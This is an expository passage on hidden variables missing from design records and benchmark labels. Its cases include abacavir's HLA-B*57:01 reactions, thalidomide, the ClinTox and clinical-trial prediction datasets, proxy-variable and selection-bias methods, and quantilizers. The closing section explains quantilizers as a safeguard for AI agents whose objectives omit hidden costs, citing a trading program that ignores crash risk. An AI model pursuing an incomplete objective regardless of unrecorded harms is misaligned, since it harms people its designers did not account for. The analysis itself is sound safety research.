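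Adding the gene to the record would separate carriers, who have a 48% risk of a reaction, from patients with almost no risk, but it would not make the best classifier more accurate. Without the gene, the best classifier predicts no reaction for all 842 patients and is wrong about 23 of them. With the gene, it makes the same predictions, because slightly fewer than half of carriers react. The gene is still valuable because a doctor with other HIV drugs available would not accept a 48% risk.

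Mallal and colleagues estimated that testing 100 patients like theirs would prevent about four diagnosed reactions, but would also deny abacavir to two carriers who could have tolerated it.

Nobody can yet say which carriers will react to the drug. *Keystone Epitope Theory* puts the share who tolerate it at about 45%, and reports that in mice another kind of T cell actively maintains this tolerance. It proposes that a reaction also requires T cells left over from an earlier viral infection that also recognize the altered fragments. If so, the patient's infection history is another unrecorded variable.

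### One molecule in two populations

The variant is much more common in some populations than in others. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* gives frequencies of 0 to 0.28% for Black people and 4 to 7.9% for White people. It calls these allele frequencies, which normally means shares of gene copies, but they look more like shares of people, because 48 of 718 White patients (6.7%) in PREDICT-1's control group were carriers. The calculation below therefore treats them as carrier frequencies. If they are shares of gene copies, the confirmed reaction rates would roughly double in both populations, and the ratio between them would barely change.

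The expected rate of confirmed reactions is the share of carriers multiplied by 0.479. This is the same kind of average as the one over transport and firefighting, but it is taken over carriers and non-carriers. In PREDICT-1, the rates of diagnosed reactions were 61.2% among carriers and 4.5% among non-carriers. The table applies these rates to 10,000 patients who take abacavir without screening.

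| Share of carriers | Carriers | Confirmed reactions | Diagnosed reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28% (highest figure for Black people) | 28 | 13 | 467 |
| 4% (lowest figure for White people) | 400 | 192 | 678 |
| 7.9% (highest figure for White people) | 790 | 379 | 899 |

Even the two closest figures for confirmed reactions differ fourteenfold. A model given only abacavir's structure would have to predict the same rate for both populations.

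The difference in carrier rates could also determine whether the reaction was discovered before approval. Suppose a company tested abacavir on 1,000 patients. It would expect about 19 confirmed reactions in the population with 4% carriers, but only 1.3 in the one with 0.28%, with a 26% chance of seeing none. A dataset could therefore record the same molecule as causing this reaction or as free of it, depending on where the company ran its trial.

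False-positive diagnoses hide most of the difference between the first two rows. Confirmed reactions differ fourteenfold, but diagnosed reactions differ by less than half. In the first row, only about 17 of the 467 diagnoses would be in carriers, so the gene would seem to explain 4% of the reactions. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* describes an early study in which only 8 to 16% of Black patients with a diagnosed reaction had the variant. False positives may explain that low figure, and Mallal and colleagues made the same argument about such results.

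The calculation assumes that carriers face the same risk in every population and that non-carriers face none. The second assumption matters more where carriers are rare. PREDICT-1's confidence interval allows for confirmed reactions in up to 0.5% of non-carriers, which would add up to 50 cases to the 13 in the first row. Better evidence comes from SHAPE, an American study that recruited both Black and White patients. *Parsing interindividual drug variability* reports that, in both groups, all patients with reactions confirmed by a patch test were carriers.

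American and European regulators now require the genetic test before treatment. *First large, multicenter, open-label study utilizing HLA-B*5701 screening for abacavir hypersensitivity* (2008) reports that, after screening in a diverse North American population, doctors suspected a reaction in fewer than 1% of patients. That is lower than the 3.4% in PREDICT-1's screened group, possibly because doctors who knew that their patients lacked the variant were less likely to attribute a fever to abacavir. If so, the recorded diagnosis depends partly on what the doctor knew.

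### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. It caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in an estimated 10,000 or more children before manufacturers withdrew it in the early 1960s. The embryo was most vulnerable between about three and five weeks after conception, so a tablet that was harmless to one woman could severely harm the child of another who took it during those weeks.

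In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Patients who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. These controls helped make approval possible, but a record of the molecule does not include them.

A model of molecular structure could still have usefully predicted that thalidomide harms human embryos, which is as true today as it was in 1960. But "unsafe" and "approved" are judgments about a molecule together with its patients, the disease and the precautions taken. If a dataset allows only one such label per molecule, thalidomide's label would depend on the year the dataset was compiled.

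Even a label that covered only harm to embryos would need to specify the species. Rats and mice are much less sensitive to this effect than humans, so a test on pregnant rodents could have missed it.

### What a toxicity label leaves out

*MoleculeNet* (Wu, Ramsundar and colleagues, 2017), a collection of benchmarks for machine learning in chemistry, introduced ClinTox, a widely used dataset that attaches labels of this kind to 1,491 drugs. Its two yes-or-no labels are whether the FDA approved the drug and whether the drug failed a clinical trial because of toxicity. The approvals and the failures come from separate databases. A model receives the molecule's structure, usually as a string of text, and predicts the labels.

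Because the dataset has separate labels for trial failure and approval, it can represent a drug that failed in one trial and was approved for another use. But it has no column for the dose, the disease or the patients, so a model cannot learn from it why the outcomes differed.

Later users often reduce the two labels to one. *Dual-Modality Representation Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) does so because the labels are almost perfectly correlated. The *Toxicity Prediction Task Overview* from TDC, a public collection of drug-discovery benchmarks, also presents ClinTox as a single yes-or-no question. Merging the labels barely changes average scores because few drugs have conflicting labels, but it discards one of the outcomes for those that do. This removes the cases in which something other than structure most clearly mattered, much as cleaning Matbench's glass data removed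 alloys with conflicting results.

*Enhancing Molecular Property Prediction with Auxiliary Learning and Task-Specific Adaptation* (2024) notes that ClinTox outcomes also reflect patients' genetic predispositions, their environment and how researchers evaluated the drug. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) adds that approved drugs greatly outnumber failures. A model that predicted "safe" for every drug would therefore be right most of the time.

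An approved drug can still be toxic. Doxorubicin, a standard treatment for breast cancer, may damage the heart in up to 5% of patients. Doctors accept that risk when treating cancer but would not accept it when treating a headache. *UniTox* (Silberg, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that records toxicity separately from approval, with ratings for 2,418 approved drugs. To produce the ratings, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o read each drug's official labelling and summarize the harms to different organs. The dataset leaves out withdrawn drugs. It also rates each drug as a whole, so abacavir would have the same ratings for carriers and non-carriers.

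### Adding the disease and the patients

To predict the results of clinical trials, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *HINT*, combined a drug's structure with the disease it was meant to treat and the trial's eligibility criteria, which state who may take part. They observed that an earlier model that used only disease data could not distinguish two drugs for the same disease. A model that uses only structures has to give every trial of the same drug the same chance of success, even when the trials enroll different patients.

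*MMCTOP* (Aparício, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models that received a single kind of information with one that received every kind. It used samples from two collections of trials, TOP (23,350 trials) and CTOD (16,225). Phase I trials mainly test safety, phase II trials look for signs that a drug works, and phase III trials usually compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in many patients. The scores are the area under the curve (AUC), the percentage chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 50.

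| Trials | Structure only | Disease only | Eligibility only | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP, phase I | 53.4 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 69.1 |
| TOP, phase II | 52.9 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| TOP, phase III | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 56.3 |
| CTOD, phase I | 54.2 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 77.5 |
| CTOD, phase II | 55.1 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| CTOD, phase III | 56.0 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 72.9 |

Molecular structure alone predicted trial results only slightly better than guessing. Disease alone and eligibility criteria alone each did better in all six comparisons. This fits the argument, since a trial's result depends on who takes the drug and for what disease.

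Aparício and colleagues did not add or remove inputs one at a time, so the table does not show how much either kind of information adds to structure. The full model also received summaries, descriptions and enrolment numbers. In three of the six rows, it did less than two points better than a model using disease alone. Either the text adds little information about the outcome beyond what the disease provides, or the model failed to use the text.

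The scores also differ widely between studies. Fu and colleagues reported AUCs of 81.7, 76.1 and 72.6 for HINT in the three phases. When Aparício and colleagues ran HINT on their sample of TOP, it scored 54.7, 52.7 and 56.1. The studies selected and divided their trials differently, but the gap is so large that neither set of scores is a good estimate of how predictable trials are.

Part of the difficulty may be the definition of success. Fu and colleagues counted a trial as successful if its main result had a p-value below 0.05. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if the drug had no effect, and it depends on the number of patients as well as on the drug. The same modest benefit can miss the threshold in a trial of 50 people and pass it easily in a trial of 5,000.

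*ClinicalReTrial* (2026) comes closer to a removal test. It masked eligibility statements one at a time and measured how much the predicted chance of success changed. For a trial in patients with narrowed neck arteries, the requirement that an ultrasound scan show more than 30% narrowing accounted for 18% of the total weight of the eligibility text. This shows that the model relied on disease severity, but not that a different threshold would have changed the trial's result.

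Eligibility criteria can also include genetic tests. *DeepImagine* (2026), another system for predicting trial results, lists biomarker status among the patient characteristics that these criteria specify. Two abacavir trials could study the same disease and differ only in a criterion that excludes carriers of the HLA-B\*57:01 allele. A model with access to that criterion could in principle learn to predict fewer reactions in the trial that excludes carriers.

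### Where structure predicts toxicity well

A molecule's structure predicts some toxic effects well. In the Ames test, a laboratory exposes bacteria to a chemical and checks for mutations. Models given only the structure typically have AUCs of about 85 to 90% on public collections of Ames results.

Many mutagens react directly with DNA, or turn into something that does, and chemists can often recognize the group of atoms responsible. The test also uses standard bacterial strains and a standard procedure, so little besides the molecule varies. Nearly every molecule therefore has a pass probability close to 0 or 1, and the argument about missing variables is weak here.

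This success is compatible with the poor results for clinical trials. Companies screen out many mutagens and other obviously toxic molecules in the laboratory before trials. The drugs that reach trials have passed the tests whose results are easiest to predict from structure, so their failures probably depend more on doses, diseases and patients.

Some harms depend on both a molecule's structure and the circumstances. A large enough overdose of paracetamol will damage almost anyone's liver, while the usual dose is safe for most people. The structure helps explain the damage, but a toxicity label that omits the dose cannot be correct for both doses.

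Rare immune reactions are at the opposite extreme from the Ames test. *Why drug exposure is frequently associated with T-cell mediated cutaneous hypersensitivity reactions* describes abacavir as the only drug known to activate T cells by changing which protein fragments a cell displays. A model trained on chemical structures would therefore have only one positive example of this mechanism. The antiviral drug acyclovir binds in the same groove as abacavir, but *Keystone Epitope Theory* reports that it changes the displayed fragments much less and does not cause the reaction.

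*Human Leukocyte Antigen (HLA) and Immune Regulation* suggests that chemists might be able to modify abacavir so that it still works against HIV without provoking T cells. To find such a version, they would need to test candidates against the HLA groove, whose shape the drug's record does not include.

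## What can stand in for the missing variable

Chemists can test modified versions of abacavir against the HLA groove because earlier researchers compared the genes of patients who reacted to the drug with those of patients who did not. That comparison used information from outside the drug's design record, as people had to do in most of the other cases.

| Case | Recorded | Missing | Proxy in the record | How people learned more |
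|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Fuselage shape | Overloads, other service loads, small flaws | Window shape, for typical stress only | Tank tests, wreckage and an inquiry |
| Heart valve | Opening angle and size | An unidentified difference in manufacture, and the patient's age and size | None for valves made to the same drawing | Factory records and patient follow-up, which did not settle the cause |
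| Steel | Composition | Heat treatment | Partial, because makers design many steels for one treatment | Steelmakers knew it already |
| Proteins | Amino acid sequence | Which sequences arose in evolution, and under what conditions | Partial, because similar sequences suggest common ancestry | Laboratory tests of good and bad variants |
| Air tankers | Aircraft design | Missions, load history, cracks | None | A crash investigation and flight recorders |
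| Abacavir | Molecular structure | The patient's HLA gene | None | Genetic comparisons and a randomised trial |

Laboratory tests of proteins made it less important to know which sequences evolution had tried, although they did not show which ones it had. More records of the same kind would not have revealed the Comet's overload, the tanker's crack or the patient's gene.

The argument has four premises, and extra information can make one of them false. We may then be able to recover an average, a range or a pass probability, but only sometimes the boundary itself.

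### Two clues to one hidden load

In the bracket example, customers fit brackets made from drawing B to bigger machines, so B brackets meet heavy loads more often. Suppose the workshop wants to know what share of B brackets would pass if customers fitted them to the same mix of machines as all the brackets. In world 1, where flaws cause failure, 30% would still pass. In world 2, where heavy loads cause failure, 60% would pass, because 40% of all the brackets meet a heavy load. The workshop cannot tell from the pass and fail labels which answer is right.

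Now add two columns to the dataset. One is the salesperson's note on whether the customer's machine looked large, and the other is whether the machine uses a lot of energy. Suppose that salespeople write "large" for 90% of the machines with heavy loads and 30% of the others, and that energy use is high for 80% and 20% respectively. The workshop knows none of these four percentages. In world 2, it would see this among its B brackets:

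| Salesperson's note | Machines with high energy use | B brackets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 72.5% | 12.5% |
| Not large | 35% | 75% |

Across all brackets, 44% of machines have high energy use. Mixing the two rows in the proportions 24% and 76% also gives 44%. If energy use depends only on the load, that mixture must contain the same share of heavy loads as the whole population. Its pass rate is

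0.24 × 12.5% + 0.76 × 75% = 60%

which is the right answer for world 2. In world 1, both rows would have a pass rate of 30%, so the mixture would too. The two extra columns therefore distinguish the worlds, although nobody has measured a load.

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved the general result. A confounder is a variable that affects both the choice of x and the outcome, as the load does here. With proxies Z and W, their formula is

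P(y | do(x)) = P(y | Z, x) P(W | Z, x)⁻¹ P(W)

where do(x) means giving every customer drawing x. The first factor is a row of outcome rates, one for each value of Z. The second is the inverse of a table showing how often each value of W occurs with each value of Z, and the last is a column with the overall frequencies of W.

The formula requires two kinds of independence. Among brackets with the same load, energy use must be unrelated to the note and the drawing. Among brackets with the same load and drawing, the note must be unrelated to whether the bracket lasts. Salespeople who looked at the energy bill before writing their notes would violate the first condition, and the workshop might not notice from the data.

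Each proxy also needs at least as many categories as the hidden variable, and the table must have an inverse. With two categories, this means the note and energy use must be correlated within each drawing, which the workshop can check. A weak correlation makes the answer unstable. For A brackets, the proportions are 164% and −64%, so the formula extrapolates beyond both rows, which magnifies small sampling errors.

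One proxy is less useful. If the workshop averaged the two rows using only the overall frequency of "large" notes (54%), it would get a pass rate of 41%, which is closer to the correct 60% than the raw figure of 30% is. Miao and colleagues can sometimes use a single proxy to test whether x has any effect.

Even two proxies may not determine the boundary. To find the pass rate at each load, the workshop also needs to know how often a machine with a heavy load has high energy use. Without that, the data in the example fit any pass rate from 0 to 12.5% for B brackets under heavy loads. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, showed that two proxies can sometimes reveal such error rates too. This requires the stronger assumption that energy use is connected with the outcome only through the load. If that holds and the tables meet some conditions,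 the workshop can recover the pass rate at each load.

Proxies can therefore give the model other information about u, contrary to the premise, but they require columns that most design records lack. The heart valves show how hard suitable columns are to find. Suppose that Shiley made more 70-degree valves in its worst years, so that poor manufacture exaggerated the apparent effect of the angle. The weld date and the fracture rate of other valves in the batch are plausible proxies for quality, but the method would fail if every valve in a batch had the same angle, because the angle would then affect the batch's fracture rate.

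### Assuming a bell curve

The same premise also fails if researchers assume a mathematical form for the unrecorded part. The best-known example comes from economics, where researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs. *Sample Bias As A Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977 working paper; revised and published in 1979) treats the bias from such a sample as a missing term in a regression, and derives that term for the case in which the unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

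The workshop has a similar problem if it wants to know how strong its B brackets were when new. It can measure the strength of the survivors, but the others have broken. SAS's *The QLIM Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the equation for the survivors as

y = xβ + ρσλ(wγ) + v

Here y is strength, xβ is the average strength for the whole population with record x, and v is random error. The number wγ measures how likely a bracket with recorded variables w is to survive. The standard deviation of strength among brackets with the same record is σ, and ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on strength and those on survival. The function λ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point divided by the area under the curve to the left of that point. It is large when few brackets survive, because those few are the most unusual.

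Suppose that half the customers run their machines for one shift a day and half for two, and that their choice has nothing to do with the strength of the bracket. The survivors look like this:

| Customer's machine | B brackets that pass | Average strength of survivors | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | 50% | 104.0 kilonewtons | 0.798 |
| Two shifts | 10% | 108.8 kilonewtons | 1.755 |

Both groups started with the same average strength, so selection must account for the whole difference of 4.8 kilonewtons. Dividing by the difference in λ, 0.957, gives ρσ = 5. Selection raised the average of the one-shift survivors by 0.798 × 5, or about 4 kilonewtons, so the original average was 100 kilonewtons.

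The calculation depends on the number of shifts, which affects survival but not initial strength. Without such a variable, the workshop would have one average and two unknowns, and would have to rely on the exact shape of the survivors' distribution. The workshop also needs a count of its failures, because it can't calculate the pass rates of 50% and 10% from survivors alone.

The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of the unrecorded influences on survival. If they were spread evenly between two limits instead of following a bell curve, the same four numbers would imply an original average of 98 kilonewtons. The change is small, but it could matter if a safety rule required 99.

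Heckman's method recovers the average strength of a population, not the boundary. A positive ρ would suggest that stronger brackets last longer for reasons missing from the record. That would be evidence that load is not the only thing that matters, but it would not show how strong a bracket has to be.

### Accepting a range

In Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, the starting point is that the sampling process alone cannot identify the average outcome.

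 Manski showed that if the outcome can only lie between known limits, the average must lie within a range that the data do determine. The calculation divides the population into the items whose outcome someone observed and the rest:

E[y | x] = π(x) E[y | x, S = 1] + (1 − π(x)) E[y | x, S = 0]

The workshop knows everything on the right except the average strength of the brackets that broke. Suppose every bracket's strength is between 0 and 150 kilonewtons. The 30% of B brackets that survived average 104.8, so the average for all B brackets is between 0.3 × 104.8 = 31 and 31 + 0.7 × 150 = 136. The width of this range is the share of missing outcomes times the distance between the limits. It is 105 kilonewtons for B and 15 for A, because 90% of A brackets survive.

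The same reasoning applies to polishing, if we assume only that it never breaks a bracket that would otherwise have lasted. The pass rate after polishing then lies between 90% and 100% for A and between 30% and 100% for B. The rates are at the top of both ranges in world 1 and at the bottom in world 2, so no analysis of the pass and fail labels can narrow the ranges. But if polishing an A bracket costs more than a ten-point improvement in the pass rate is worth, the workshop can rule it out without learning why its brackets fail.

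When people choose whether to get a treatment, the range for its effect is always wide. *Partial Identification*, a tutorial, works through an example in which 63.6% of trained people and 25.4% of untrained people have jobs. Nobody knows what share of the trained people would have jobs without training, or what share of the untrained people would have jobs with it. If each unknown rate can be anything from 0 to 100%, the range for the effect of training is 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. Without further assumptions, the 38-point gap therefore doesn't show that training helps.

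These ranges describe what someone can conclude as long as the argument's premises hold. Any further assumption, such as the one about polishing, narrows them.

### What failed parts add to their labels

Labelled failures do not break any of the premises either, since the argument already covers a model that has each item's pass or fail result. They are still worth collecting, because they reveal π(x), which survivors alone do not. The number of parts that must be tested depends on how rare failure is. If 3,000 parts of one design all pass, an engineer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 fail, but with only 30 parts that limit rises to about one in ten.

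A broken part contains much more information than the label "fail", and examining broken parts can help distinguish world 1 from world 2 when even a million labels could not. Suppose that flaws and loads are independent among B brackets. In world 1, every broken B bracket has a deep flaw, so finding one without a deep flaw rules out world 1. In world 2, only 70% of broken B brackets have a deep flaw, because flaws have nothing to do with the failures. If the workshop is in world 2 and examines ten broken B brackets, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one without a deep flaw.

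An engineer who stops after examining a few broken brackets can be misled. In world 2, there is about a one in three chance that the first three broken brackets all have deep flaws, and the engineer might then blame the flaws. Examining intact brackets as well guards against this mistake, because in world 2 they have deep flaws just as often. Comparing broken and intact heart valves guarded against the same mistake about weld flaws, which earlier reports had blamed.

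Once an engineer has examined the flaws, though, the dataset includes a measurement of u, which violates the premise that the model receives only records and labels.

### What accident reports and textbooks can supply

Accident reports and textbooks explain, for example, that metal fatigues and that sharp corners concentrate stress. The premise that the model has no other information about u is therefore also false for engineers who have read such texts and for language models trained on them.

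Probability theory shows how such knowledge combines with the dataset. By Bayes' rule, the odds of world 1 against world 2 after seeing the data are

P(world 1) / P(world 2) × P(data | world 1) / P(data | world 2)

The two worlds produce the same data with the same probability, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Suppose a language model has read about many broken brackets and assigns an 80% probability to flaws being the cause. After a million pass and fail labels, that probability should still be 80%. The model can estimate that 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 30% = 86% of B brackets would pass after polishing. This estimate is a reasonable basis for a decision, but the 80% comes entirely from the model's reading.

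The reading is limited by what earlier investigations found. No text could have linked abacavir to HLA-B\*57:01 before researchers found the connection, and the published accounts of the heart valve still differ on what went wrong in the factory. But for the air tankers, NASA had published measurements of firefighting loads in 1974, 28 years before the crash near Walker. A model that had read them could have warned that an inspection schedule for military transport might not suit a tanker, though it could not have detected the 12-inch crack under a doubler on the aircraft that crashed.

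Tests of language models on engineering problems should therefore separate general knowledge from knowledge of the particular part. A quiz about fatigue measures only general knowledge. A harder test would use pairs of parts made from the same drawing, in which one part failed. Before seeing any inspection results, a good model would give both parts the same chance of failure and ask for the measurements most likely to distinguish them. The failures should also be more recent than the model's training data, because that data may include the outcomes of famous accidents such as the Comet's.

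Language models can also help fill in missing columns. The UniTox dataset used GPT-4o to turn drug labels into toxicity ratings, and a similar program could extract records of weld repairs or heavy landings from maintenance logs. This works only if someone noticed the event and wrote it down.

### Measuring a few parts, or changing them

The most direct remedy is to measure u, and a small sample can be enough. If we again assume independence, 21% of B brackets have a deep flaw but meet only light loads, and another 21% meet a heavy load without a deep flaw. Each would pass in one world and fail in the other. If the workshop measures both variables for ten randomly chosen B brackets and waits a year, there is only a 0.4% chance that none is informative.

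Choosing between two candidate boundaries is easier than finding an unknown one, which would take more measurements. Rare failures also call for a different sample. If one part in 1,000 fails, 1,000 random measurements would include about one failure. Engineers can instead examine the failed parts and a random sample of all parts, then combine the results with the overall failure rate:

P(fail | u, x) = P(u | fail, x) × (1 − π(x)) / P(u | x)

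Suppose half of the failed parts have a loose fit, compared with 5% of all parts. The failure rate for loose parts is then 0.5 × 0.001 / 0.05, or 1%, which is ten times the average. A large set of pass and fail labels is valuable here because it gives an accurate value of π(x), which the small samples cannot.

The sample has to represent all the parts that people made. If the workshop measures only survivors, selection bias returns, but outside data can sometimes correct it. Suppose half the B brackets use steel from one supplier and half use steel from another. Brackets from the first supplier's steel have an average strength of 120 kilonewtons and 50% pass, while those from the second's average 80 kilonewtons and 10% pass. Five sixths of the survivors then use the first supplier's steel, so the survivors average 113 kilonewtons. Invoices show that the workshop bought equal amounts from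 both suppliers, so it can weight the two groups of survivors equally and get the correct average of 100 kilonewtons.

*Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* develops this idea for continuous quantities, using bank loans as its example. A bank learns whether people default only if it lends to them. It can fit a regression to the loans it made, predicting default from income and other facts such as spending. It then applies that regression to a sample of people whom the bank did not select. A second regression, fitted to those predictions, gives the average default rate at each income. Financial literacy may affect both income and default, so the method also adjusts for the person's job, which is recorded, as a stand-in for financial literacy.

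Like the correction with census data, this works only if selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts. In the workshop, survival must be unrelated to strength among brackets from the same supplier. That is often false in engineering, because weakness itself makes parts break. The method works better for filters that act through recorded quantities than for filters that act directly on the property of interest.

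Qiu and colleagues show that outside data can also let researchers make weaker assumptions about the shape of a distribution. If researchers know how background characteristics are distributed in the whole population, as they may when a health database has a matching census, they can recover the average effect of a treatment under a wider range of distributions. Qiu and colleagues still assume that no unrecorded variable affects both the treatment and the outcome.

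Changing u is sometimes easier than measuring it. If the workshop polishes five randomly chosen B brackets, all five will pass in world 1. In world 2, the chance that all five pass is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The workshop learns what polishing does without measuring any flaws or loads. Hünermund and Bareinboim describe a more general use of experiments, in which researchers manipulate one variable to help find the effect of another that they cannot manipulate directly.

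Group-level information about u can also help, even if the workshop still has only one label per bracket. Suppose sales records show that 40% of A brackets now go to machines with heavy loads, up from 10% in an earlier year. If the pass rate of A fell from 90% to 60% between those years, the loads are the likely cause. If it stayed at 90%, the loads probably had little effect.

### Copying survivors and choosing among them

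When none of this information is available, a designer can still imitate the designs that were selected, and the copies will tend to meet some of the unwritten requirements that selection enforced. But most designers want the lightest or cheapest design that a generative model can produce, and searching for it can undo this benefit. A lighter bracket, for instance, may have less spare metal to carry loads that nobody recorded.

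Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) analyses a compromise called a quantilizer, which ranks the options by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. Taylor had in mind software agents whose instructions omit something important. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, gives the example of a program that earns money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. The same mathematics applies to designs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a generative model under a suitable condition, such as a minimum score.

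Let b(x) be the probability that the generative model proposes design x, and let Q(x) be the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Let c(x) be a hidden cost that is never negative. The expected hidden cost under Q is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost under b.

The proof is short. A design in the top fraction has its probability divided by q, so Q(x) = b(x)/q. A design below the cutoff has Q(x) = 0, and a design exactly at the cutoff falls somewhere between. In every case Q(x) ≤ b(x)/q. Multiplying by c(x) and adding up over all designs gives

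Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(x)c(x)

Nothing in the proof requires anyone to know c, which is why the bound is useful for unrecorded variables.

For the brackets, let the hidden cost be the chance of failure, 1 − π(x). A model that perfectly imitates the survivors proposes A three times out of four, and 25% of the rebuilt brackets fail. The table compares the bound with what would happen if the workshop wanted light brackets.

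| Fraction q | Highest failure rate under the bound | Failure rate if B is lighter | Failure rate if A is lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| 0.1 | No guarantee | 70% | 10% |

At q = 0.1 the formula gives 250%, which guarantees nothing because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%. To guarantee a failure rate below 30%, the workshop could discard no more than the heaviest sixth of the proposals. The bound is much more useful when failures are rare. If the base failure rate is 1%, the failure rate when choosing from the top tenth is at most 10%.

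Optimising can also reduce failures if the score happens to favour the safer design, as the last column shows. The bound covers the worst case, and the workshop cannot tell from the survivors alone which case it is in.

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains why no other rule has a better guarantee. If a rule gives some design more than 1/q times its original probability, the hidden harm might all lie in that design, and the bound would fail. Always choosing the top design is the extreme case. For a given limit on how much any probability may rise, a quantilizer gets the best score because it raises the top designs to the limit and drops the rest.

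Whether to use one depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose a random proposal saves nothing, a random pick from the top half saves £10 on average, and the lightest design saves £25. The table gives the saving minus the expected cost of failure in the worst case.

| Cost of a failure | Imitate | Pick from the top half | Take the lightest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | −£5.00 | £0 | £5 |
| £35 | −£8.75 | −£7.50 | −£10 |
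| £100 | −£25.00 | −£40.00 | −£75 |

Picking from the top half has the best guarantee only in the middle row. When failures do little harm, the workshop may as well take the lightest design, and when they do a lot of harm, it should imitate. Carey likewise expects imitation to be best for many scores, and a quantilizer to help where fairly common options are much better than average. He adds that if hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits that offset them.

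Designers often generate n candidates and keep the best one, and a similar bound applies. The chance that they keep design x is at most the chance that it appears among the n candidates, which is at most n × b(x). Keeping the best of ten therefore raises the expected hidden cost at most tenfold.

Choosing the parts of a larger product separately is more dangerous. A machine with ten parts might fail only if all ten come from the lighter half of their designs. This happens in about one in 1,000 machines if a model proposes each part independently, but in every machine if the designer picks each part from the lighter half. Selection doubles the probability for each part, so it multiplies the probability for the whole machine by 1,024. To keep the increase to at most a factor of two, the designer would have to rank complete machines and choose at random from the top half.

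Calculating the bound also requires a base failure rate, which a dataset of survivors does not supply. The three histories that produced the workshop's survivors imply failure rates of 25%, 40% and 55% for rebuilt brackets. The failure rate among brackets chosen from the top half could then be as high as 50%, 80% or 100%. To find out which applies, the workshop has to build and test a random sample of the model's proposals. If 25 out of 100 fail, the true base rate is probably between 17% and 35%, so the limit for the top half could be as high as 70%.

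A measured failure rate remains valid only while people make and use the parts as before. In the air tanker example, design X fails 2% of the time in transport flying and 40% in firefighting. If a model's wings fail at the same rates, moving them from transport to firefighting raises the limit on the top half's failure rate from 4% to 80%, even with the same model and selection rule. A new welder or steel supplier could also change the base rate, and the workshop would have to test a new sample.
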